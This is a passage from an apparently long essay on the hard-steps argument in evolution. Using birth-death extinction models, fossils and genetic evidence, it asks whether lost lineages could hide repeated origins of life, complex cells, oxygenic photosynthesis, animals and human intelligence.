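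Equal rates of 0.1 over a billion years illustrate both results, if we assume that every start came near the beginning.

| Starts of life | Chance that life survives | Chance that survivors share one start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | 59% |
| 300 | 95% | 16% |

By Carter's reasoning, our existence doesn't show that life started many times, even if a single start would almost certainly have failed. Observers exist only on planets where life survived, however unlikely that was. Someone who counts our existence as evidence for a crowded universe would conclude that it also shows there were many starts.

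With 100 starts in the table, life takes hold on most planets and still looks unique more often than not. With 300, it takes hold almost everywhere, but a single surviving clade would be surprising. Extinction can therefore hide an easy transition only within a fairly narrow range, where the expected number of surviving clades is around one.

Sober and Steel (2002) note that all living things could share a common ancestor even if life began several times, provided that the descendants of all but one origin died out. They add that early lineages may also have exchanged genes. *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor* points out that the survival of our form of life doesn't imply that it was unique or superior. If rivals existed, they probably disappeared soon. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* argues that they must have gone extinct very early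 in evolutionary history, which fits the model, where most clades that die out do so within tens of millions of years.

The model treats the starts as independent, but they may have helped or harmed each other. *Stem Life* suggests that chemical systems with no descendants may have been necessary for life to begin, because they provided an environment where the earliest living systems could thrive. In that case, the extinct systems were part of a single origin and shouldn't count as separate attempts.

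### Vermeij's evidence from ages and clade sizes

Raup and Valentine showed that extinction could have hidden repeated origins, and Vermeij looked for signs that it had. He thought that innovations such as photosynthesis, seeds and even language are so useful that evolution would produce them again, at different times and in somewhat different forms. He disagreed with Stephen Jay Gould, who held that the history of life depends on so many improbable events that it would hardly ever repeat itself.

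Vermeij compiled the dates of 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique, including the genetic code and sex, and compared them with the dates of innovations that had evolved repeatedly. Mills and colleagues report that the unique ones were significantly more likely to date from the Precambrian, which ended about 540 million years ago. We would expect this pattern if evidence of repeated origins disappears over time as lineages die out. Suppose an innovation had ten other origins, and the resulting lineages split and went extinct at equal rates of 0.1 per lineage per million years. The chance that all ten have died out, making the innovation look unique, is 16 percent if they arose 50 million years ago, 82 percent if they arose 500 million years ago, and 95 percent if they arose 2 billion years ago.

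However, the hard-steps model predicts much the same thing. The Precambrian makes up 88 percent of Earth's history, so if unique innovations arose at random times, we would expect about four of the five usual candidates to be Precambrian, and four are. Older innovations have also had longer to block their rivals. The dates are therefore consistent with loss but do little to favour it over the alternatives.

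A later study of molluscs raises the possibility that unique innovations cluster early in the history of life because most novelty really did appear then. Vermeij and Tracy Thomson catalogued 96 new traits that appeared over 540 million years of mollusc history, among them the coiled shell and the muscular foot. According to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined*, 46 of them appeared in the first 96 million years, or about one every 2 million years, and the rate then fell to about one every 9 million. Most molluscs have shells that fossilize well, so loss from the fossil record is a smaller problem for them than for Precambrian microbes. Vermeij now says that "in the earliest stages, events are unique", and that later ones repeat.

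But molluscs are a large, long-lived clade, so part of their early burst may be due to survivorship. Lineages that happened to split quickly at the start would have had more chances to acquire new traits. Budd and Mann think this link between splitting and change in form is plausible, though biologists have found it hard to demonstrate.

Vermeij also compared clade sizes. He counted the species in each clade that had an innovation that evolved repeatedly and fairly recently, such as the labral tooth. Mills and colleagues report that 50 to 75 percent of the clades with a fossil record had five species or fewer. The photosynthetic species of the amoeba *Paulinella* fit the same pattern, with only three known.

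A clade's chance of survival depends heavily on its size. If speciation and extinction rates are both 0.1 per species per million years, a clade of five species has a 5 percent chance of lasting another billion years, while a clade of 500 has a 99 percent chance. If most of the clades that first acquired complex cells were as small as the clades of toothed snails, we should expect nearly all of them to have gone extinct.

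Clades with major innovations may have been less vulnerable to extinction than clades with minor ones. *Innovation and evolution at the edge*, Vermeij's survey of snails with the labral tooth, counts 608 species, of which 251 are alive. The tooth helps a snail eat other animals, which is a minor improvement to an existing way of life, and its repeated origins usually left small clades. The eukaryotic cell and oxygenic photosynthesis opened new ways of life, and an innovation of that kind might give its clade a much larger surplus of splitting over extinction. But the advantage may have come only after the innovation had improved, and a clade with a crude early version could have been as vulnerable as any other. Nobody has comparable figures for major innovations because, by assumption, their other clades are missing.

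### Two origins that merge on the tree

Extinction isn't the only way to lose evidence. Two lineages with separate origins can both survive and still look like one clade.

Suppose a trait evolves in lineage A and again in a related lineage B, while lineage C never has it. The tree would reveal two origins if it showed that A was more closely related to C than to B. Biologists test this by looking for genetic changes that A and C share because they happened after B branched off and before A and C separated. If that interval was short, few such changes occurred. Later changes at the same positions in the genes overwrite them. Given enough time, a gene becomes saturated, meaning that further changes no longer make two lineages look more different.

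Suppose the interval lasts 10 million years and 2 billion years pass afterwards. A useful position must change during the interval and then stay unchanged in both A and C. Positions that change quickly will be overwritten, and positions that change slowly probably won't change in the interval at all. Even at the best possible rate, about one change every 4 billion years, only about nine positions in 10,000 would be useful. Chance resemblances elsewhere in the gene can easily swamp them. If biologists can't resolve the branching, a single origin will usually be the simplest history to assume.

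Vermeij thought saturation could hide repeated origins when they happened in close relatives or within a short time. Saturation matters less for the candidate steps if the surviving lineages are far apart on the tree, because many more changes then separate them. It would more plausibly hide two origins among closely related bacteria than two origins of eukaryotes from different archaea.

### Do traits built by many genes leave traces?

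Barrow and Tipler required that many genes encode a hard step, to avoid mistaking a trait that evolved several times but survives in only one lineage for one that evolved once. They reasoned that a trait encoded by many genes could hardly disappear without a trace, so if it is found in only a single clade, it evolved only once.

The premise is reasonable for lineages that lose a trait and survive. Whales lost their hind legs, and living whales still have small remnants of the pelvis. But an extinct lineage has no descendants to carry such traces. Pterosaurs evolved powered flight, which must have involved many genes, and no living animal inherited any part of it from them. We know that they flew only because their bones fossilized. Since information is lost mainly when lineages die out, the traces are missing in the cases where they are needed.

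Microbes can also pass genes to distant relatives, so a living bacterium may carry a gene from a lineage that vanished long ago. Such a gene could stand out because it split from its known relatives before its host's lineage split from its own relatives. This lends some support to Barrow and Tipler's idea after all, because a trait with more genes has more chances to leave one behind. If each gene independently had a 1 percent chance of reaching a surviving lineage, a trait with 100 genes would leave no trace 37 percent of the time, while a trait with 1,000 genes would almost always leave one.

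The 1 percent is made up, and nobody knows the real figure for lineages that lived 2 billion years ago. A stray gene also doesn't show that its donor had the whole trait. And genes could pass only between organisms that read them the same way. A second origin of life with a different genetic code, or with no genes of our kind, would leave nothing our ancestors could use. The absence of foreign genes is therefore some evidence against lost lineages within our own tree, such as rival eukaryotes, but very little evidence against lost forms of life with a separate origin.

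### Would abundant microbes have died out?

The rates in the birth-death model come largely from animals with fossils. A snail species may live along one stretch of coast, but a successful microbe can have vast numbers of cells across an entire ocean, and chance alone is unlikely to kill them all. If ancient microbes rarely went extinct, information would have been lost most slowly when most of the candidate steps took place.

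Butterfield (2007) describes a fossil record that supports this worry. Before the Ediacaran period, which began 635 million years ago, nearly all life was microscopic. It had low diversity, looked much the same everywhere, and hardly changed in form. He attributes the livelier evolution that followed to animals, which drove each other and other organisms into escalating competition.

Budd and Mann calculated the chance that a clade survives if survivors typically reach 1,000 species after 500 million years. The chance is 1 percent if the extinction rate is 0.5 per million years, 8.2 percent if it is 0.1, and 56 percent if it is 0.01, at which a typical species lasts 100 million years. They consider such long-lived species implausible for the past 540 million years but say they may be plausible for the Proterozoic, the eon before that. At that rate, ten other origins would all have died out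 only about 0.4 percent of the time, so the single clade of eukaryotes would again be strong evidence that there were few others.

That figure requires species to last a long time and to split more than twice as fast as they go extinct. If both rates were 0.01, a clade would have a one in 11 chance of surviving a billion years, and there would be a 40 percent chance that ten others all died out in that time. The low, steady diversity that Butterfield describes suggests that the two rates were close. Fossils of simple cells can also hide turnover, because one lineage may replace another without any visible change in shape.

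Abundance can't protect a lineage that has only just appeared. However the eukaryotic cell arose, its first population was small and probably local, and a bad season could have ended it. The evidence that microbes are durable comes from lineages that had already become common, so it makes the loss of established rivals less plausible but doesn't make early failures any less likely.

### Extinction can itself make a step hard

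A clade that dies out disappears from our evidence and can no longer produce observers. Suppose a transition happens every 100 million years on average and 1 percent of the resulting clades last. A lasting clade then appears once in 10 billion years on average, which is longer than Earth's habitable window. If only one clade in 1,000 lasts, the average wait is 100 billion years. Observers need a transition whose descendants survive, and that step is hard even if the transition itself is easy.

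Extinction lowers the chance of success less if lineages need to survive only until the next step. With equal speciation and extinction rates of 0.1 per lineage per million years, a clade has a one in 11 chance of lasting 100 million years, compared with one in 101 for a billion. Genetic saturation or a poor fossil record can also hide an origin whose lineage survived, which doesn't lower the chance of success. Within the narrow range where about one clade survives per planet, the step can succeed on most planets and still look unique. For these reasons, a single surviving clade is weaker evidence for a hard step than it first appears.

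Seeing only one clade is never evidence that a step was easy. If the step was easy, the chance of seeing no other clade is $e^{-ms}$, which is at most 1, and if it was hard, the chance is also close to 1. Extinction can at most make that observation about equally likely under both theories. To show that a candidate step was easy, we would need evidence of other origins, such as a fossil with the trait from a different lineage, or a second living clade.

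Extinctions don't affect Carter's timing argument, because it uses only when observers arrived and the length of the window, and neither depends on how many rival lineages died out. Extinction could help explain why a step was completed late, if the early attempts all failed. But this explanation works only if lasting lineages were slow to appear, in which case most planets like Earth might run out of time before getting one, as Carter concluded.

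## Complex cells, photosynthesis and animals: evidence of lost origins

Extinction could have erased other origins of any candidate step, but that doesn't mean it did. Biologists can look for lost origins of the eukaryotic cell, oxygenic photosynthesis and animals in rocks, in genes and in living organisms that have partly repeated one of these steps.

### What the eukaryotic cell required

The eukaryotic cell took several more steps to evolve after a bacterium settled inside an archaeal host. Many of the bacterium's genes moved to the host's chromosomes, probably when some of its descendants burst and spilled their DNA. The host then had to make the proteins these genes encode and send them back into the bacterium, which required a new import system. Once import worked, the bacterium could lose its own copies of the genes, and it became a mitochondrion that couldn't live alone. Booth and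 Doolittle note that biologists now usually regard import as the hardest part of the transition. All mitochondria share the same import machinery, and many biologists take this as the best evidence for a single capture.

The other features of complex cells also go back to LECA. Porter and Riedman (2023), in *Frameworks for Interpreting the Early Fossil Record of Eukaryotes*, list a nucleus, an internal skeleton, a system of internal membranes and a distinctive set of sterols (the family of fats that includes cholesterol) among the features that define living eukaryotes.

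None of this shows that complex cells evolved only once. The biologist Eugene Koonin, reviewing *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, had no doubt that living eukaryotes share an ancestor, but found the argument that their origin was a unique event unconvincing. Booth and Doolittle similarly argue that when biologists say eukaryotes arose once, they can only mean that there was one last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA), and that any other lineages with similar features have died out or escaped discovery.

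### Did complex cells need more energy?

In 2010 the biochemist Nick Lane and the biologist William Martin argued that no cell could become complex without mitochondria. A respiring bacterium makes its fuel on its cell membrane. If its diameter doubles, it has four times as much membrane but eight times as much volume to supply. Some bacteria grow very large, but they keep thousands of copies of their whole genome near the membrane, because genes must be close by to control respiration. The extra energy is spread over these extra copies.

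Mitochondria solve this problem by putting the energy-producing membranes inside the cell. They have kept only a few genes, mostly for respiration, so a cell can make thousands of copies of those genes without copying all its others. According to *Early evolution without a tree of life*, Lane and Martin calculated that mitochondria provide 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy per gene, compared with only about 20 times more from breathing oxygen. They argued that a cell needs this extra energy to try out large numbers of new proteins.

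Lane and Martin's data were fairly thin. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* reports that they compared 12 eukaryotes with 55 prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells lack nuclei). Booth and Doolittle also doubt that complex cells need so much energy. Lane had written that a eukaryote could in principle support a genome 200,000 times larger than a prokaryote's, but humans have at most five times as many genes as the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The parasite *Trichomonas vaginalis* has some 60,000 genes, although it gets no energy from mitochondrial respiration.

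*Trichomonas* is limited evidence because it may have inherited its complexity from ancestors that respired. It shows that a complex cell can survive without the surplus energy from respiration, but not that one could evolve without it. Booth and Doolittle reply that there is no reason to think evolving a new trait takes more energy than maintaining it.

Lynch and Marinov (2018), in *Response to Martin and colleagues*, reject the energy argument altogether, saying that several lines of data contradict it. The biologist Paul Schavemaker takes a more moderate view, described in ASU News' *New research on the emergence of the first complex cells challenges orthodoxy* (2022). He found no sharp energy barrier between simple and complex cells. In his view, the first eukaryotes could have lived without mitochondria, and only their larger descendants needed them.

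Even if Lane and Martin are right that complex cells need a bacterium living inside a simple cell, their argument doesn't show that the step was improbable, because it doesn't establish how often such a pairing arises. In a passage that Booth and Doolittle quote, Lane calls the origin of eukaryotes "a genuinely unlikely sequence of events, for it happened only once". His evidence for improbability is therefore the single origin itself, which blocking or loss could also explain.

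The best-known case of one prokaryote living inside another is in mealybugs, sap-feeding insects that carry a bacterium called *Tremblaya*, which contains another bacterium, *Moranella*. *Tremblaya* has only about 120 genes left and depends on *Moranella* for many of the functions it has lost. This shows that a cell that cannot engulf food can still take in another cell that lives inside it long-term. However, the insect protects and feeds *Tremblaya*, and an archaeon in the ancient ocean had no such host.

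### Which came first?

How improbable the merger was may depend on when it happened. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* sets out one view, that the bacterium arrived early and most of the cell's other new features, including the nucleus, evolved in response. *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology* also gives the bacterium the leading role, but says the order in which the new traits appeared is unknown. If the early-arrival view is right, one rare event between two simple cells may have set off the whole transition.

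Kay and colleagues tested the order by dating genes that duplicated before LECA. Living eukaryotes inherited both copies of each gene, and the differences between the copies indicate how long ago the duplication happened. Many of these genes have known functions, so their dates suggest when the cell acquired each ability. An internal skeleton, internal membranes, a nucleus and machinery for swallowing other cells all seem to have evolved between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago. The mitochondrion came later. If these dates are right, the host became fairly complex without mitochondria, which would be impossible according to the energy argument.

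Two studies from 2026 also conclude that the mitochondrion arrived late, according to Science Media Centre Spain. One of them, by Moisès Bernabeu, Toni Gabaldón and colleagues, concludes that the early eukaryotic lineage also picked up genes from other bacteria and from giant viruses. The biologist Iñaki Ruiz-Trillo cautions that these genes needn't be traces of separate partnerships, because bacteria exchange genes so freely that the mitochondrion's ancestor may already have been carrying them.

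If the host acquired the mitochondrion late, the capture itself looks easier. A host that already swallowed other cells would have taken in bacteria all the time, and only had to fail to digest one. But the difficulty may then lie in evolving such a host, which took up to 750 million years by Kay and colleagues' dates and which no other known archaea have done. The living Asgard archaea suggest that the host inherited some of the features it needed. Javaux describes two species that biologists have grown in the laboratory, both with a flexible skeleton of the protein actin and long protrusions from the cell. The common ancestor they share with us probably had some of these features too.

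### Extinct relatives and separate mergers

The claim that complex cells evolved more than once can confuse extinct relatives with separate origins. A lineage that branched off from ours after the merger and later died out would be an extinct relative, because its mitochondria came from the same capture as ours. A second origin would require a separate merger, in which a different archaeon took in a different bacterium. Only separate mergers would show that the merger was easier than it seems.

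Booth and Doolittle argue that many near-eukaryotes lived at the same time as our ancestors. Unless every feature of the complex cell appeared at once, in what they call a "once-in-a-universe cataclysmic miracle", some lineages must have had only some of these features. Perhaps the one that survived was just lucky. Porter and Riedman also think there were many extinct relatives, and that a billion years of gradual change in these lineages would produce the great gap between modern prokaryotes and eukaryotes without an abrupt transformation.

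This is strong evidence that extinct relatives existed, and it also helps us estimate how often they died out. If our ancestors' lineage gave off one side branch every 10 million years during the billion years before LECA, there were 100 branches, and biologists have found no living descendants of any of them. For there to be even a 5 percent chance that all 100 died out, each must have had less than a 3 percent chance of surviving until now. The branching rate is a guess, and survivors may yet turn up, since nobody knew of the Asgard archaea before 2015. But if survival was this rare among near-eukaryotes, the lineages from a few separate mergers could easily have died out too.

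Booth and Doolittle argue that the merger was repeatable by comparing it with other partnerships. Leafcutter ants and the fungus they farm have evolved together for about 10 million years, and neither can live without the other. In one bacterial partnership, green sulphur bacteria surround a swimming cell that depends on the food they make and has lost many of its own genes. These examples show that unrelated organisms often become dependent on each other. They are weaker evidence of how often one prokaryote comes to live permanently inside another, which Booth and Doolittle accept is extremely rare.

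They also point out that any detailed evolutionary history is improbable. If life started again, it wouldn't produce kangaroos or Mozart, but we don't conclude that marsupials or composers needed a special stroke of luck. This is a fair reply to anyone who multiplies together the odds of every event on the way to LECA. Carter's argument, however, depends only on the odds that some cell capable of leading to observers would evolve, which could be high or low however unlikely our own particular cells were.

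### Fossils of early complex cells

Chemical fossils are the clearest evidence of extinct relatives of living eukaryotes. Living eukaryotes make sterols in a long series of chemical steps. In 2023 Jochen Brocks and colleagues at the Australian National University reported remains of simpler sterols, from early in that series, in rocks between about 1.64 billion and 800 million years old. They concluded that the organisms that made them were widespread and probably included stem eukaryotes as well as some bacteria. According to Big Think's account of this work, the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) lived about 1.6 billion years ago, but its descendants became dominant only about 900 million years ago.

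If stem eukaryotes were the main producers of the sterols, then extinct relatives of the crown group lived alongside it for hundreds of millions of years. This weakens the objection that abundant microbes rarely die out. But the sterols can't show whether the cells that made them came from a separate merger. Another archaeon with its own captured bacterium could have made the same molecules, and some living bacteria make simple sterols without any merger.

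Cell-shaped fossils are also hard to interpret. Porter and Riedman describe hollow spheres from South Africa, up to 300 micrometres across and 3.2 billion years old. If each was a single cell, some lineage had already evolved a way to support large cells, though living bacteria have done so in several ways too. The spheres could also be envelopes around whole colonies. In Gabon, 2.1-billion-year-old rocks contain lobed structures up to 12 centimetres wide, which may be the remains of large organisms or unusual mineral growths. Porter and Riedman expect to find fossils of this age that look like eukaryotes but come from unrelated lineages. They warn that palaeontologists will be tempted to call them eukaryotes anyway, because nothing else alive today looks similar.

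Mills and colleagues extend this warning to the better fossils from the middle of the Proterozoic, many of which have features of complex cells but belong to no living group. They suggest that some may come from independent fusions of archaea and bacteria, while most palaeontologists treat these fossils as stem or crown eukaryotes. Palaeontologists usually assign a fossil to the crown group if it has a feature found only in one of the group's living branches. No similar test exists for a separate fusion, because fossils almost never preserve the machinery that would distinguish one kind of mitochondrion from another.

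According to a new argument, more of these fossils belong to the crown group. *Clade Dynamics Support An Early Origin Of Crown Eukaryotes* (Cowing, 2026) summarizes a study that estimated LECA's age with the birth-death model. If a group diversifies quickly, its oldest surviving branches tend to separate soon after the group begins. A LECA as late as 1.2 or 1.4 billion years ago would therefore imply diversification much too slow to produce the 2.5 to 10 million species of eukaryotes alive today. The study puts LECA at no later than about 1.7 billion years ago and predicts that palaeontologists already have crown-group fossils they haven't recognized. A late LECA could still be right if early eukaryotes diversified slowly and then sped up.

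The fossil record is also too sparse to rule out much. Porter, Riedman and colleagues compiled every species they could find from 1.89 billion to 720 million years ago. They had 713 occurrences of 181 species, or about one occurrence for every 1.6 million years across the whole planet. The number of species recorded at any time closely tracks the number of rock formations sampled. A small clade that acquired mitochondria independently could have lived and died during this period without leaving a recognizable fossil.

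Genetic evidence doesn't settle the question either. *Uniting sex and eukaryote origins in an emerging oxygenic world* gives two explanations for why every eukaryotic innovation traces back to a single ancestor. Either only one group of prokaryotes was ever driven towards complexity, or other "evolutionary attempts" went extinct. The innovations are consistent with both explanations. There is good evidence that our cells had relatives that are now extinct, but so far separate mergers are only a possibility that the evidence can't rule out.

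### Organelles that formed later

After LECA, eukaryotes captured other bacteria and turned them into organelles, the specialized compartments of a cell. The oldest of these captures produced the plastids of plants and algae. The amoeba *Paulinella* later captured a different cyanobacterium, whose descendants are called chromatophores. Until this was discovered, biologists had thought the plastid capture was unique. Some of the chromatophore's genes have moved to the amoeba's nucleus, including three for parts of the light-capturing machinery. The amoeba makes these proteins and sends them into the chromatophore, so it seems to have evolved the import step that biologists had thought so difficult.

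In 2024 Tyler Coale, Jonathan Zehr and colleagues reported another case in *Science*. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a cyanobacterium that converts nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. The cyanobacterium divides in step with the alga and imports proteins that the alga makes, so the researchers classed it as an organelle and named it the nitroplast.

| Organelle | What it does | Approximate date of capture | Living species descended from the capture |
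|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Releases energy from food | 2.25 to 1.7 billion years ago | All eukaryotes |
| Plastid | Photosynthesis | More than 1.03 billion years ago | More than 500,000, mostly land plants |
| Chromatophore | Photosynthesis | 90 to 140 million years ago | Three known |
| Nitroplast | Nitrogen fixation | About 100 million years ago | One alga and its close relatives |

Two of the three captures since LECA happened in the last 140 million years, about 8 percent of the time available. If captures happened at a steady rate and all of their clades survived, the chance that at least two of the three would be so recent is about 2 percent. If most of the clades instead died out, with the equal splitting and extinction rates of 0.1 per million years used earlier, old captures would be much less likely than recent ones to have living descendants, and the chance would rise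 to 54 percent. Eukaryotes would have had to capture about a hundred organelles to leave three surviving clades at these rates.

That is only a rough calculation from three cases. Suitable hosts may also have been more common in recent times, which would explain the dates without any extinctions. But Vermeij's theory of information loss does predict this pattern. Mills and colleagues think that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out in the Precambrian, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognize it as a second origin of plastids. If it had left no fossils, we would have no evidence of it at all.

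These captures make it unlikely that turning a bacterium into an organelle is a hard step. But each host was already a complex cell. *Paulinella* probably adapted a transport system that its ancestors had used for other purposes, and it belongs to a group of amoebas that feed by engulfing their prey. If Kay and colleagues are right about the order of events, the archaeal host of the first mitochondrion had similar machinery and *Paulinella* is a good comparison, but it is of little use as one if that host was a simple archaeon.

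### Oxygenic photosynthesis

Most photosynthetic bacteria use light to take electrons from substances such as hydrogen sulphide or dissolved iron. Water is far more plentiful, but it holds its electrons much more tightly. Cyanobacteria use it by running two photosystems (clusters of pigment and protein) in series. Photosystem II uses light to pull electrons out of water, then photosystem I uses more light to give those electrons enough energy to turn carbon dioxide into sugar.

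Photosystem II also needs a catalyst, a small cluster containing manganese. To make one oxygen molecule, the cluster must take four electrons from two water molecules, so it stores the effect of four photons before releasing the oxygen. Oxygen damages many of the iron-sulphur parts that other photosynthetic bacteria rely on, so the first oxygen producers also had to protect or replace those parts.

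The evidence for a single origin of oxygenic photosynthesis is good. Watson notes that among prokaryotes only cyanobacteria have the coupled photosystems and the water-splitting catalyst, and that all photosynthetic eukaryotes got them from cyanobacteria. Every known oxygen producer splits water in the same way. The chemistry is intricate enough that lineages that evolved it separately would probably have differed in at least some details, as chlorophyll and rhodopsin systems do.

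Some parts of oxygenic photosynthesis seem to have been easier to evolve. The two photosystems probably arose when one ancestral system was duplicated and the copies specialized. Bains and Schulze-Makuch describe how pigments that first protected cells from ultraviolet light could have come to capture energy. But they find no living organism that splits water in a different way or has an intermediate form of the process.

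Traces of ancient oxygen don't show whether another oxygen-producing lineage existed and vanished, because they don't identify the organisms that made the oxygen. Watson cites evidence of brief rises in oxygen as early as 2.9 billion years ago, which could have come from early cyanobacteria, their extinct relatives or an unrelated lineage. Living bacteria could still carry genes from a vanished oxygen producer, because genes for photosynthesis move between distant groups. Chlorophyll-based photosynthesis occurs in five groups of bacteria, although the ability to make chlorophyll seems to have evolved only once. No known bacterium carries the remains of a second water-splitting system, but most genes of extinct lineages presumably disappeared with them.

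Blocking is a more promising explanation than loss, but the dates are a problem. Watson estimates a delay of about half a billion years between the first oxygenic photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation. If the average wait for the step had been 100 million years, we would expect about five more origins during that delay, when oxygen hadn't yet accumulated in the air and so couldn't have blocked them. Cyanobacteria would have had to stop their rivals by direct competition. That would be harder if, as Bains and Schulze-Makuch suggest, the first oxygen producers lived in fresh water on land, where sulphide and iron were scarce, and were slow to spread from there.

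The ladder explanation works better for the period after the Great Oxidation. Oxygen blocks the simplest ways of making chlorophyll, so photosynthetic bacteria that still used them could survive only in places without oxygen. Those places often supply sulphide, so bacteria there would gain little from evolving the ability to split water.

If nothing had blocked later origins, the single origin of oxygenic photosynthesis would be fairly strong evidence that the step is hard. Cyanobacteria have been making oxygen for at least 2.4 billion years. If the average wait for an origin were a billion years, the chance of no second origin since then would be at most about 9 percent. Of the three candidates here, oxygenic photosynthesis has the least evidence of lost origins, so it should be the most difficult for a sceptic about hard steps to explain.

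### Animals

Multicellular life has evolved dozens of times, but complex multicellular life, with specialized cells that depend on one another, is estimated to have evolved far fewer times. The estimates vary with the definition. Porter and Riedman count at least six origins among living eukaryotes, while Bains and Schulze-Makuch count three, for animals, plants and fungi. Booth and Doolittle quote an estimate of two.

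The number of origins of complex multicellularity also matters for the eukaryotic cell. Every complex multicellular organism is a eukaryote, and people often infer that only eukaryotes could have become one. Booth and Doolittle answer that if there were only two or three origins, all of them could easily have occurred in eukaryotes by chance. If prokaryotes and eukaryotes were equally likely to become complex, two origins would both fall among eukaryotes a quarter of the time. With six origins the chance is only one in 64, so their objection depends on a definition strict enough to keep the count low. Even six origins within one clade aren't fully independent, because the lineages may all have inherited something helpful from LECA.

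The argument for animals as a hard step is narrower and rests on phagocytosis, the ability to swallow other cells, which the stiff walls of plant and fungal cells prevent. Phagocytosis helps animals feed, fight infection and build their bodies. Animals also have far more cell types than plants or algae, according to Watson, and most of those cells have lost the ability to reproduce or feed themselves. Single-celled eukaryotes had long been swallowing their food, but only one lineage of them is known to have produced large bodies made of such cells.

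We don't know whether observers need this kind of body. Walled organisms might find it hard to evolve muscles and nerves, since walled cells can't easily change shape or move past one another. But nobody has shown that intelligence requires phagocytosis, and if it doesn't, the relevant step is complex multicellularity, which evolved several times.

The best candidates for a lost origin are the large, strange organisms that lived for about 60 million years before the main burst of animal evolution in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Some of them, the rangeomorphs, had branches that repeated the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, like the fronds of a fern. No living animal is built that way. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that many of these organisms weren't animals but a separate lineage that evolved large bodies and died out. Evidence against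 him in at least one case came in 2018, when Ilya Bobrovskiy, Brocks and colleagues found that fossils of *Dickinsonia*, a flat, ribbed organism, contained the remains of cholesterol, which is typical of animals. Porter and Riedman report that palaeontologists think the rangeomorphs, too, were early relatives of most living animals, which would make them another extinct branch of an origin we already know about.

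Extinction is a weaker explanation for the apparent single origin of animals than for that of complex cells, because large organisms leave better fossils. In more than 500 million years of a fairly good record, palaeontologists haven't found a second group with animal-like bodies that arose independently. But the time is short enough that a single origin is weak evidence of difficulty. If animal-like bodies took a billion years to evolve on average, the chance of no second origin in the 600 million years since the first would still be 55 percent. If the step were hard, the chance would be close to 100 percent, so the lack of a second origin favours a hard step by less than two to one. The evidence would be weaker still if existing animals blocked a second lineage by eating its earliest forms, which would have had to be small clumps of soft cells.

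## Human intelligence: extinct relatives and independent lineages

All eight lists that Mills and colleagues compared include *Homo sapiens*. Taken literally, this step is almost certain to be unique, because every species evolves only once. Carter's argument depends on a broader step, the evolution of any species that can build a scientific civilization.

Authors disagree about what makes this step difficult. Carter suggested a late change in the brain. Watson counts the whole combination of traits that separates us from our closest animal relatives. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the obstacle is symbolic language. The answer depends largely on which abilities other animals share with us, and on whether they inherited them or evolved them separately.

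### What other animals can do

Animals that use tools and solve new problems have evolved on several distant branches of the animal tree. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes Betty and several similar cases. The table also includes chimpanzees for comparison.

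| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | about 6 million years ago | Making tools, learning techniques from each other |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | Using tools, judging number, recognizing themselves in a mirror |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on ways of using them, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
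| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | Using tools, remembering, communicating by sight |

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, so complex brains must have evolved separately in their line and ours.

Humans are the only living species known to have cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last. Chimpanzees in West Africa were cracking nuts with stones more than 4,000 years ago, and they still do it in much the same way. Humans also seem to be the only living species with a language in which speakers can combine symbols without limit to describe things that are absent or imaginary.

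Mills and colleagues regard the difference between human and animal intelligence as one of degree. They cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability unique to humans "without any precursors". This is good evidence that human intelligence did not appear suddenly from nothing, but a step can have precursors and still be hard. For example, many bacteria had photosystems, but only one lineage is known to have used them to split water.

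### Neanderthals and Denisovans

Hominins are humans and all the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Several kinds were alive 100,000 years ago, including Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia and Denisovans further east. Genetic estimates suggest that their ancestors separated from ours roughly 600,000 years ago.

Neanderthals used fire, made stone tools in several planned stages, and fixed stone points to handles with tar they made from birch bark. They buried some of their dead, although archaeologists dispute what the burials meant. The evidence that they could speak is indirect. A Neanderthal skeleton from a cave in Israel has a hyoid, the small bone that supports the tongue, shaped much like ours. This is compatible with speech but does not show whether Neanderthals had grammar.

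Much less evidence survives of what Denisovans could do. Scientists identified them from DNA and a few fossils. Other humans also used the Siberian cave where their remains were first found, so it is hard to tell who made the tools and ornaments there. Some abilities may be older than our species. Prokopenko and colleagues report that hominins were using ochre, a red or yellow pigment, by 400,000 to 320,000 years ago, before the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*.

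Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and researchers disagree about why. Shulman and Bostrom state that humans caused the extinction of all the other hominins. Mills and colleagues consider this possible but debated. The dates favour some human involvement, since Neanderthals had survived several ice ages and then disappeared from most of Europe within a few thousand years of our arrival. But their populations were also small and inbred, so a harsh climate or bad luck could have wiped them out. Some joined our ancestors, and people outside Africa still get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. All of these explanations can be partly true, because a small population is easier to displace or absorb.

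### Why a lost hominin isn't a second origin

If modern humans displaced the Neanderthals, they may have eliminated the only other species on Earth capable of advanced technology. Neanderthals were our close relatives and inherited most of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with us, so their existence is not strong evidence that such species evolve easily.

If the improbable event was a combination of free hands, upright walking and a demanding social life, which arose in one group of African apes several million years ago, then Neanderthals and modern humans both owe their intelligence to it. Twenty more hominin species would add no evidence, since they would all descend from the same improbable event. Neanderthals are therefore evidence only about steps that happened after their line separated from ours. If both lines invented burial or ornaments independently, those inventions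 were probably easy for a large-brained hominin, but they could still be nearly impossible for a crow.

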